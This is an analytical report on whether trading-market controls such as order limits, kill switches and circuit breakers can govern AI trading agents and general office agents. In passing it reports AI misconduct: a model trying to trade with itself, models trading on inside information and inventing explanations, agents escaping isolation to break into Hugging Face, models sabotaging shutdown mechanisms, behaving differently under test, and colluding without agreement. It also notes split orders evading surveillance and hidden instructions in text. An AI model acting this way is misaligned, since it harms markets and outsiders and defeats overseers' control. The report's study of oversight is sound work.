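Size limits and price collars apply to an order regardless of what produced it, so they should work as well on an AI agent as on any other trader. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,680 sessions of a simulated market, using two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute in each 12-minute session, the model received the order book, its open orders, its trades and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders.

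The task was to buy 40 lots cheaply in half the sessions and to make a market in the other half. Some prompts included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. The pre-trade controls also varied. The strictest version rejected orders that were too large, orders at a third price level on the same side, orders that would trade against the model's own orders, and orders that would bring its total on one side above a cap. Surveillance rules then checked each session for patterns that resemble spoofing and for self-matches, in which a trader buys from itself, which creates a false appearance of trading.

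Neither model set off an alert while buying. All the alerts in market making were for self-matches:

| Model and prompt | Sessions with a self-match, no controls | Same, strictest controls | Average lots both bought and sold, no controls | Same, strictest controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
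| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |

The zeros were inevitable because the controls rejected exactly the orders that the self-match rule is designed to detect. They show that the control worked, but not whether Sonnet had stopped trying to trade with itself. The controls rejected 16 such orders, so it was still trying. A firm that supervises an agent should therefore monitor its rejected orders as well as its trades.

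The controls also reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on price levels, which is meant to stop traders from stacking deceptive orders. Sonnet was apparently quoting at several prices, as honest market makers do.

The reminder worked less consistently. It reduced Sonnet's self-matches with no detectable loss of trading, but Haiku traded less and had hardly any self-matches to prevent. A firm can't assume an instruction that improves one model will also improve another model or the next version of the same one.

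Splitting an order is still an easy way around a limit on its size. Nandi and colleagues used search programs to look for weaknesses and found schedules of split orders that evaded all the surveillance rules. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 schedules they tested, but it also flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions. If a broker had 1,000 such sessions a day and an analyst spent 15 minutes on each false alarm, clearing the day's 150 false alarms would take 37.5 hours.

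The market in these experiments was simple, and the models made only 12 decisions per session, so the results are better evidence about the controls than about how often agents would misbehave on a real exchange.

Kill switches also work on any trader, if they don't depend on the agent. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven of the designs had published code, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research projects, but builders copy them, and the most popular has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Banks may not be much better prepared. In a Wolters Kluwer survey that Wang and Saxena cite, 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

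### Testing something that varies

The testing that RTS 6 requires suits a fixed algorithm, because replaying a bad day once shows what the algorithm would have done. An AI agent can act differently each time the same day is replayed, so a single replay shows only one of the things it might have done.

Sonnet matched its own orders in a third of the sessions that had no controls or reminder. A tester who ran one such session would have a two-in-three chance of missing the problem, and one who ran five would still have a 13% chance of missing it. Haiku did it in only 3 of 240 sessions without controls, so a tester would need about 240 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

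Running that many tests is cheap. All 1,680 sessions in the study cost $18.60, or about a cent each. Choosing what to test is harder, because an agent can read any text, and nobody can list every headline or hidden instruction it might encounter.

Breeden also noted that some models behave differently in tests than in real situations. A firm can partly address this by relying more on the small live trades that RTS 6 already requires, because a test with real money in a real market has no artificial features for the agent to detect.

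Change control is harder when the model belongs to someone else. ESMA's broad definition of a material change would cover a new version of the language model, but the firm has to know when the version changes. The firm can insist on a fixed version and repeat its tests before moving to another. A small investor who connects an agent to a brokerage account has no testing department and may never learn that the model has changed.

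### Explanations on request

Senior managers at the hedge fund in Hansen and Borch's study rejected a model because nobody could explain its predictions. A language model will generate a fluent explanation for any trade on request, which could make managers more willing to approve its use.

An AI agent's explanation for a trade may be false. *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* (2024) describes an experiment that put language models under heavy pressure to make money. Some traded on inside information and made up explanations to hide it. An order based on inside information could pass every limit on price, size and credit.

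That experiment used models that are several generations old, and newer ones refuse some kinds of misconduct. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet 5.5 to design a spoofing schedule that would evade surveillance, it declined in all 240 rounds. But they tried only one prompt, and their search programs found such schedules anyway.

Investigators would do better to look at what the agent read than at its own account of its reasons. If a firm saves every message, news item and price that went into a decision, along with the agent's reply, investigators can check whether any of it was inside information. They can also rerun the decision many times without that information to see whether the trade depended on it. This would give them better evidence than they usually have about a human trader's motives.

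### One headline and 400 sellers

Suppose 400 investors each own 1,000 shares of the same company, and their agents all use the same language model. A false report of fraud appears, and every agent places an order to sell all its investor's shares. No investor is selling more than they own, and each order is small enough to pass the broker's checks, but together the agents are trying to sell 400,000 shares within seconds.

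Wang and Saxena measured how three language models traded one position, then filled an artificial market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. In another experiment, without false news, they started with a crash about as large as the one in 2010 and added 400 agents that sold when prices fell. The crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

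Limit up-limit down, the US rule that pauses trading in single shares, did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. The real rule waits up to 15 seconds before a pause, so it may do little about a sudden fall that soon reverses or stops short of the edge of the price band. Two controls removed both effects: an automatic order freeze that took effect without waiting for the language model, and hard loss limits outside the model.

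How seriously to take this depends on how alike real agents would be. In the simulation, agents with the same model did the same thing at the same time. Real investors give their agents different instructions and own different shares, and other traders would buy if the price fell too far. But agents from different suppliers may not be very independent. Wang and Saxena cite a study of ten AI forecasters in a prediction market whose combined opinions were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If all pairs of forecasters are equally correlated, the usual formula for the number of independent opinions is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of forecasters and r is the correlation. A result of 1.4 implies a correlation of about 0.68, at which even a million forecasters would be worth fewer than 1.5 independent ones.

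Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November 2026 about traders who use a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

In June 2026, BIS's *Project Logos* announced that the BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank would observe language models acting as portfolio managers in an artificial market. The three institutions want to find out what makes agents act alike, whether this amplifies price moves under stress, and how to prevent it. The project is under way and has not yet published results.

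### Collusion without an agreement

Programs can also learn to avoid competing with each other. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, records what each one earns and gradually chooses the most profitable ones more often. Suppose two such programs both have data showing that a share priced at $50 is worth $51. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents, and both pay the final price.

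| What they do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2,500 | $50.50 | $1,250 each |
| Both compete | 3,333 | $50.67 | $1,111 each |
| Only one holds back | 2,500 and 3,750 | $50.63 | $938 and $1,406 |

If both programs are holding back, either could gain $156 by suddenly buying 3,750 shares. But the price would rise further than usual, and the other program may have learned to respond by competing for the next two rounds. That would cost the first program $139 a round, or $278 in total, so both earn more by continuing to hold back.

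In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market with several reinforcement-learning traders that had information about an asset's value. The programs learned to earn more than they could have by competing, although nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't communicate. In some simulated markets, the programs used price moves as a trigger for punishing one another.

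When random trading made prices too noisy for that, the programs still colluded because of a flaw in how they learned. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck stopped making such trades, so it never learned that they were usually profitable. All the programs had this flaw, so they all traded too cautiously. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices reflected the asset's value less accurately, which hurts other investors.

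Existing controls are poorly suited to dealing with collusion between trading programs. Order limits stop programs from trading too much, so they don't catch programs that collude by trading too little. Surveillance staff would find no messages between the firms, and no instruction like Sarao's request for software that cancelled his orders. Laws against price-fixing generally require some form of agreement.

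It is unclear how likely such collusion is in practice. The simulated programs learned over a very large number of rounds in a market whose rules stayed the same. In a real market, a new firm could enter and take the profits the others were passing up. The danger is probably greatest where a few firms with similar systems trade against each other for a long time.

### What regulators propose

Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop to approve every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". She was speaking about payments as well as trading, and simple arithmetic supports her view for a whole market. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts sent ten orders a day, a broker that spent ten seconds on each order would need about 640 reviewers. One small investor, though, could check ten orders in less than two minutes. The difficulty for the investor is staying attentive.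 Someone who has approved hundreds of sensible orders may click through the next one, as Citigroup's trader did.

She also raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Existing circuit breakers would halt the market if prices fell far enough. A switch aimed at one faulty model could act sooner, but its operator would need to know which orders came from that model. The algorithm codes in EU trade reports do not necessarily show whose language model a firm uses. Stopping every agent that uses the model would also remove all their quotes at once, much as happened in May 2010, when many firms' systems stopped together.

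Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned earlier about "deep trading agents", which use neural networks to trade, in his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*. He saw risks that they would make markets brittle and highly correlated and that their incentives would conflict with the public good, according to FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*. He called for rigorous testing and said that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong, according to Global Trading's report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*.

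In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In a speech on 11 November 2026, "Principals and Agents", he warned that autonomous agents could in future collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month his own committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, and asked for safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority.

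The FCA intends to rely largely on rules it already has. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said it would use the Senior Managers Regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents. It is unclear what would count as reasonable steps by a manager when an outside company can change the agent's model. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, expects risks to shift from harm within one firm towards harm to the whole system, but advises against rushing to write new rules. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by agents at registered brokers.

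### Are these risks new?

There is a good case that the risks of AI trading agents are mostly the ordinary risks of algorithmic trading. Similar funds sold the same shares in 2007, and false news set off a crash in 2013, long before anyone traded with a language model. The only violations in *TradeGauntlet* were self-matches, which ordinary programs also produce and exchanges already offer tools to prevent. An automatic halt and a loss limit stopped the simulated crashes, and Knight needed similar controls in 2012. Existing law also applies, because ESMA interprets algorithmic trading broadly enough to bring a firm's trading agents under RTS 6. On this view, regulators should enforce the present rules rather than add new ones for AI.

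This argument is persuasive for a single firm's losses, because a market maker that loses $10 million a minute needs to be disconnected whether the cause is old code or a language model's error.

The case for relying on the existing controls is less persuasive for agents that act together. The funds in 2007 held similar shares because their managers had reached similar conclusions. Thousands of small investors could now depend on the same model without knowing it, and RTS 6 imposes duties on firms, not on these customers. Agents could also read text that contains hidden instructions, a risk no one had to plan for when programs read only prices.

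Project Logos could help settle the question because its artificial market will also include simple rule-based traders, according to the outline in BIS's *Project Logos*. The case for special rules will be weak if those traders herd as much as the language models do. If the language models herd much more, limits on each firm's orders will not be enough, because every order could be within its firm's limits even when the models all trade the same way.

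## How general AI agents differ from trading algorithms

Companies use most AI agents for work other than trading, such as writing software, answering e-mail, processing claims and buying supplies. Several proposals would put these agents under controls borrowed from trading, but those controls work partly because of how markets are organised. Orders have a standard format and pass through a gateway that can reject them. Losses can be measured in money as they grow, and a known firm bears most of them. A firm can stop trading fairly safely, exchanges can undo some mistakes, and regulators have detailed records of the whole market.

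Suppose a company has three agents, one for buying supplies, one for maintaining software, and one for e-mail and documents. Roughly, this is how much of the trading setup each one shares:

| What trading controls rely on | Supplies | Software | E-mail and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard format | Mostly | Partly | Rarely |
| One gateway | If one system makes all payments | Only if the company builds one | Only if the company builds one |
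| Harm visible in money as it grows | Mostly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Known firm bears the loss | Mostly | Partly | Often an outsider does |
| Safe to stop | Usually | Depends on the task | Usually |
| Reversible errors | Returns and refunds | Mostly, in a test copy | Not once an outsider has read the message |
| Complete records | Mostly | Mostly | Split between organisations |
| One regulator over everything | No | No | No |

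### Forms and gateways

A pre-trade control can compare an order's quantity and price with limits, whatever the program's reason for sending it. FIA recommends checking the size of changed orders as well as new ones, so that a program can't get a large order through by enlarging a small one. An e-mail from a general AI agent has no quantity or price field to check. "We accept your terms" might commit the company to $200 or $2 million, depending on the attached contract. A command that deletes temporary files may differ by one word from one that deletes the customer database.

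Companies can, however, make agents use forms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, gives the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to Sydney. If the chatbot passes the request on as plain text, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class fare from the wrong airport. If the booking agent requires a form, it stops and asks for the airport and cabin class because those boxes are empty.

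Forms are less reliable between companies, because companies may mean different things by a word such as "deadline". No form can cover everything a person might promise in an e-mail. A practical design would require forms for a few serious actions, such as paying, signing, deleting and sending files outside the company, and block those actions in any other format.

A gateway that checks an agent's actions works only if the agent has no other way to perform them. A US broker's orders all pass through checks that the broker controls, but an agent with a web browser, a command line and an employee's passwords has many ways to act. A language model only produces text, and an ordinary program turns that text into e-mails, commands and payments. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, identifies that program as a natural place for a gateway. The company can restrict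 the program or take away its passwords, whatever the model writes.

Restricting an agent to permitted tools isn't enough when some of those tools are very general, because one permitted script can carry out a thousand actions. The restrictions can also be set up incorrectly. Suppose a company tells an agent to attack a simulated network in a security test, but a wrong setting has left the test machine connected to the internet. The agent might then break into a real company's systems while following its instructions. To prevent this, a script could try to reach a public website before each test and start the test only if the attempt fails.

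### Adding up child orders

The execution algorithm in the first section had a parent order for 10,000 shares. Whatever its strategy, the shares its child orders have bought, plus those they are still trying to buy, must never exceed 10,000. If they have bought 6,000 and are bidding for another 3,500, a new child order for 600 would bring the total to 10,100, so a computer can reject it. If child order 1 has bought b₁ shares and is open for another o₁, and so on, the rule is:

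(b₁ + o₁) + (b₂ + o₂) + … ≤ 10,000

The rule also applies across several layers of algorithms. If the algorithm hands 2,000 of the shares to a second algorithm, the second algorithm's orders can't total more than 2,000, and all the orders together still can't exceed 10,000, a check that Knight's router lacked.

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to "improve our supplier contracts", and the agent assigns each of 200 contracts to its own sub-agent. One gets 5% off packaging by promising the supplier all of next year's orders. Another gets faster delivery by promising a second supplier at least half of the same orders. A third gets a lower price on a vital machine part by giving up compensation for late delivery. Each has improved its contract by some measure, but together they have promised at least 150% of the packaging orders and left the factory with no compensation if the machine part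 is late. The manager's instruction includes no total that a computer could check these results against.

Checking 200 contracts for conflicts by comparing every pair would mean 19,900 comparisons. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of work. The reviewer could still miss problems that involve three or more contracts.

A computer can still count parts of the job. The manager could cap new commitments at $1 million in total, and the computer could deduct each one from that limit before a sub-agent signs, much as a broker counts open orders. The same method would have caught the double promise if someone had thought to list packaging orders as a quantity.

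Reid and colleagues also recommend narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates, so that no sub-agent can do something its parent couldn't. A computer can check this too, but permissions, unlike shares, don't run out. If all 200 sub-agents may e-mail suppliers and each sends one e-mail to the same supplier, that supplier gets 200 e-mails even though no sub-agent has exceeded its permissions. The company therefore needs limits on the total as well as on each sub-agent.

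An agent also has to check its limits when it acts. In another of the framework's examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000.

The company could make delegation more like an order by building a register in which each sub-agent reserves what it plans to promise before promising it. It could also replace the vague goal with narrow ones. Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set parameters. A sub-agent that may only ask for a discount of 2–5%, with every other term unchanged, couldn't have caused any of the conflicts above, but it also couldn't find an unusual deal that nobody at the company had thought of.

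### Harm without a running total

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that a kill switch works only if somebody can specify its triggers in advance. An agent in unfamiliar situations will often cause trouble that nobody foresaw. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the usual reply, that a company can choose measurable triggers before deploying the agent.

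Nobody at Knight foresaw that its router would run old code, but Knight only needed to foresee the kind of harm that could result. Almost any runaway buying program builds up a large position, so a working position limit would have stopped the router anyway.

Some general agents, like trading algorithms, make a profit or loss that can be monitored. When Anthropic let Claude run an office vending machine, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and had lost money by the end of the month. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, a newer version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A daily loss limit would probably have paused both experiments early, even though nobody would have predicted that Claude would sell metal cubes.

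Other harm doesn't show up in any running total. If an office agent sends medical records to the wrong address, no bank balance changes that day. A security flaw in code an agent wrote might cost nothing for six months and then cost millions in an afternoon.

Companies can instead count things that often accompany harm, such as deleted files or outside recipients. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of risks from agents, warns that a single malicious instruction hidden in a text can set off mass e-mails or data deletion. If an agent normally writes to 40 outside addresses a day and the company stops it at 200, the limit will cut the mass e-mails short, but it won't catch one e-mail with the wrong attachment. The objection from Gardhouse and colleagues is therefore much weaker for harm that builds up through repetition than for harm done in a single act.

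Agents can also end up breaking rules through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. How useful such a monitor would be in an office depends on how often it would also interrupt harmless work. An alternative is to read the model's written reasoning, but Perez notes that researchers in the field consider this method fragile and think it may not last.

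### Who bears the loss

Knight lost its own money, which gave other trading firms a strong reason to check their controls. Harm from general agents more often falls on outsiders. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the internet. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, an AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and it was four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. An exchange, by contrast, can tell immediately which member's connection an order came through.

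Even when it is clear which agent caused the harm, responsibility may be divided among the company using it, the firm that sold it and the developer of its model. The EU's AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link is hard to establish when the model, outside tools and the user's settings all contributed.

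Like companies that use AI agents, trading firms don't bear all the harm they cause, which is one reason regulators fine them. Legislators could likewise make companies liable for whatever their agents do, provided outsiders could trace an agent to its owner. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent a persistent identity linked to a named person or organisation.

Trading also has clearing firms, which guarantee their customers' trades and so risk their own money if a customer's limits are too loose. An insurer could play a similar role by refusing to cover a company whose agents had no working kill switch, though it would find leaked medical records much harder to price than a bad trade.

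### Stopping halfway

After a trading firm uses its kill switch, it still holds a position that may lose value, but it can measure that risk. Wang and Saxena recommend that a trading agent halt rather than sell when it breaches a limit, because many agents selling at once could deepen a crash.

Halting is less clearly safe for an agent that has paid 300 of a company's 500 employees or moved half of a database. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, where trained operators follow a set sequence because an abrupt shutdown can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Gardhouse and colleagues add that undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may no longer exist.

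Programmers can often make an AI agent safe to interrupt. Databases can group changes into a single transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. A coding agent can work on a copy of the software, so that stopping it leaves the live version unchanged. Many agents in use still lack these protections.

Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that created them has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend a shutdown signal that passes down to every sub-agent, with time limits and a cap on the number of sub-agents as a backup. If each sub-agent expired after 30 minutes unless its parent renewed it, one that missed the signal could run for at most another half-hour.

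Trading firms have never had to worry that an algorithm would interfere with its own kill switch. Researchers cited by Perez ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 language models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the command to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over a user's messages. The trials were artificial, and newer models have replaced many of those tested. In a separate benchmark of realistic scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%.

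Agents can also stop too easily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A kill switch should therefore work from outside the agent and verify who is using it. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) recommends several layers of shutdown instead of one switch, and checks before the agent acts.

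### Undoing a mistake

A firm that buys 1,000 shares by mistake can sell them again, usually at a modest cost, and an exchange can sometimes cancel the trade. But if an AI agent e-mails information to the wrong person, the company can't make that person forget it. *Setting up an AI agent correctly part 2 six safeguards*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, advises firms to keep backups on disconnected drives that the agent can't reach. Backups let a firm restore files that an agent deletes, but they don't help if the agent discloses them.

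Companies can delay actions that they couldn't undo. Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, during which people can still cancel a deal. Suppose an office agent writes 600 e-mails an hour to people outside the company, and each is held for ten minutes before it is sent. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 100 minutes to read an hour's e-mails, so the company would need two reviewers. If it held back only the 60 an hour that contained attachments or promises, one reviewer could check them in ten minutes.

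### Records and regulators

An agent's log can be more informative than the US audit trail of orders because it can include the text the agent read as well as what it did. But logs are hard to combine. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different versions of a deal, each company has only its own record. Reid and colleagues propose shared identities and cryptographically signed records. The signatures would show whether anyone had altered a record afterwards, but wouldn't prove that it was true when the company signed it. Some harm also results from the combination of many agents' reasonable actions, so even perfect logs would identify only the group.

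A central database of agents' logs would be a much greater privacy risk than the US database of orders, since it would contain private letters, medical files and trade secrets. It would be safer for each company to keep its own logs and give investigators access on request, as European trading firms do with records of their orders.

Investigators would also need a regulator with authority over all the companies involved. Under the AI Act, national authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office also supervises a system when the same company built the system and its model. Many office agents may not count as high-risk.

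Authority over US shares and futures is split between two agencies, much as authority over AI is divided, but the two still produced a joint account of the Flash Crash. They could start from records the exchanges already had. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain failures that have become public, so regulators would first need companies to report those they discover internally.

### Duties to build a stop

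The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the requirement assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting it is technically feasible. They also note that the provider must design ways to oversee the system, but the company using it isn't clearly required to implement them.

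Perez argues that even a working stop button wouldn't be enough, because the Act doesn't specify who should order a halt, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. A company must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. Public authorities can order a system off the market but have no power to press the button.

Perez examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. Only three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. RTS 6 also leaves many decisions to trading firms, but it at least requires them to have a policy on using the kill switch.

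In about 80% of the 1,213 harmful incidents that Perez analysed, nobody stopped the system. For agents and physical machines, there was usually no technical means to stop them. For harms such as fraud and biased scoring, someone could usually have intervened but had no clear legal authority to do so. The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI, because an agent that someone stops in time rarely ends up in a database of harm. The exact shares also depend on the judgement of the two language models, from different developers, that independently classified the incidents.

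People may not stop even when a clear rule tells them to. Airline pilots must abandon an unstable landing approach, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time.

Stops can also be too broad. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Full access did not return until 1 July. CME, by contrast, can cut off a single connection and leave every other firm trading.

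Perez proposes a duty to maintain a switch at every point where someone could halt an agent, and emergency public powers over infrastructure such as cloud computing. The first proposal is easier to support, because a company can test a narrow switch and use it without disturbing anyone else. Shutting down a cloud service might stop a hospital's records system along with a dangerous agent, so emergency powers would need similarly narrow switches to be safe.

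### Delays and circuit breakers for agents

Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest seller, which then raises its price and loses them all. They list mandatory delays and tiered circuit breakers among the possible controls for markets in which many agents act alike, but they make no policy recommendations.

Suppose AI agents for 500,000 households all respond at once to one electricity supplier's price cut. A fixed one-day delay before each switch would give the supplier time to react, but all 500,000 customers would still arrive together, like the orders that build up during a trading halt. Spreading the switches randomly over the day would reduce arrivals to about 350 customers a minute. If each agent also checked the price again before switching, those scheduled later could stay with their current supplier if the price had risen.

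*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for whole economies of agents. These would range from higher fees or rate limits for unusually active agents to a pause for all non-essential ones. Full activity would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests automated overseers that monitor such markets in real time and flag signs of fraud or wider danger.

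Controls such as trading halts suit a marketplace whose operator can see every transaction, but they are much harder to apply to agents working inside thousands of companies. Falls in the S&P 500 trigger market-wide trading halts in the US, but no index measures whether something is going wrong among office agents, and a sudden rise in their activity could simply reflect the start of the working week. Somebody would also have to decide beforehand which agents were essential, such as one that orders a hospital's medicines.

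Reid and colleagues would keep the triggers secret for circuit breakers that protect a shared resource, so that agents couldn't exploit the triggers. European volatility interruptions modestly support this approach, since trading slowed as prices approached triggers that some exchanges did not publish. But secrecy would make it harder for companies to plan for a halt or to challenge one.

Some of the optimism about applying trading's oversight methods to AI agents rests on weak evidence. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) presents trading firms as a successful case of layered oversight and states that firms with transparent internal oversight have fewer flash crashes. The case study gives no data on firms or crashes. It cites a 2012 law-review note for the claim, but the sentence quoted from the note is a proposal for stricter oversight of the largest high-frequency traders, not a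 finding. Flash crashes also happen to markets, so it is unclear how to count them by firm.

Harré also writes that layered controls ensure that failures can be contained, but the paper cited for this, in which Budish and his colleagues proposed batch auctions in 2015, is about races for speed. In 2022, Citigroup's layered controls let through part of its mistaken basket of shares.

### Controls that carry over

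Many controls for general agents would be familiar to a trading firm. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) lists logs, kill switches, rate limits, isolated test environments and human approval for sensitive actions.

Spending caps need the least adaptation. If a purchasing agent has a $50,000 cap, has paid $30,000 and has another $15,000 on order, a new $10,000 order should fail, just as it would under a broker's credit check. A cap on computing costs would also stop a coding agent stuck repeating the same task. A limit of 20 file deletions an hour would give someone time to notice a mistake before the agent emptied the drive, though it wouldn't prevent the first mistake. A company can also set permissions that let an agent draft e-mails but not send them.

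Like trading algorithms, general agents that do repetitive work are well suited to staged release. An agent that handles refunds could start with claims under $20 from 1% of customers and take on more as staff checked the results. If the company receives 100,000 such claims a month, the trial would produce about 1,000 decisions a month. But an agent that negotiates three large contracts a year would produce too little evidence to justify raising its limits.

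Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental stage, because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions nobody can list. Companies usually respond by narrowing the agent's job until an ordinary assessment can cover it. The framework also suggests judging an agent more like an apprentice, by its track record, although a company can't hold an AI system accountable as it can an employee.

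Narrowing the job makes an agent only slightly less useful when it handles refunds or routine purchases. The loss is greater in the supplier example, because an agent limited to asking for a 2–5% discount could never report that the company no longer needs the part.
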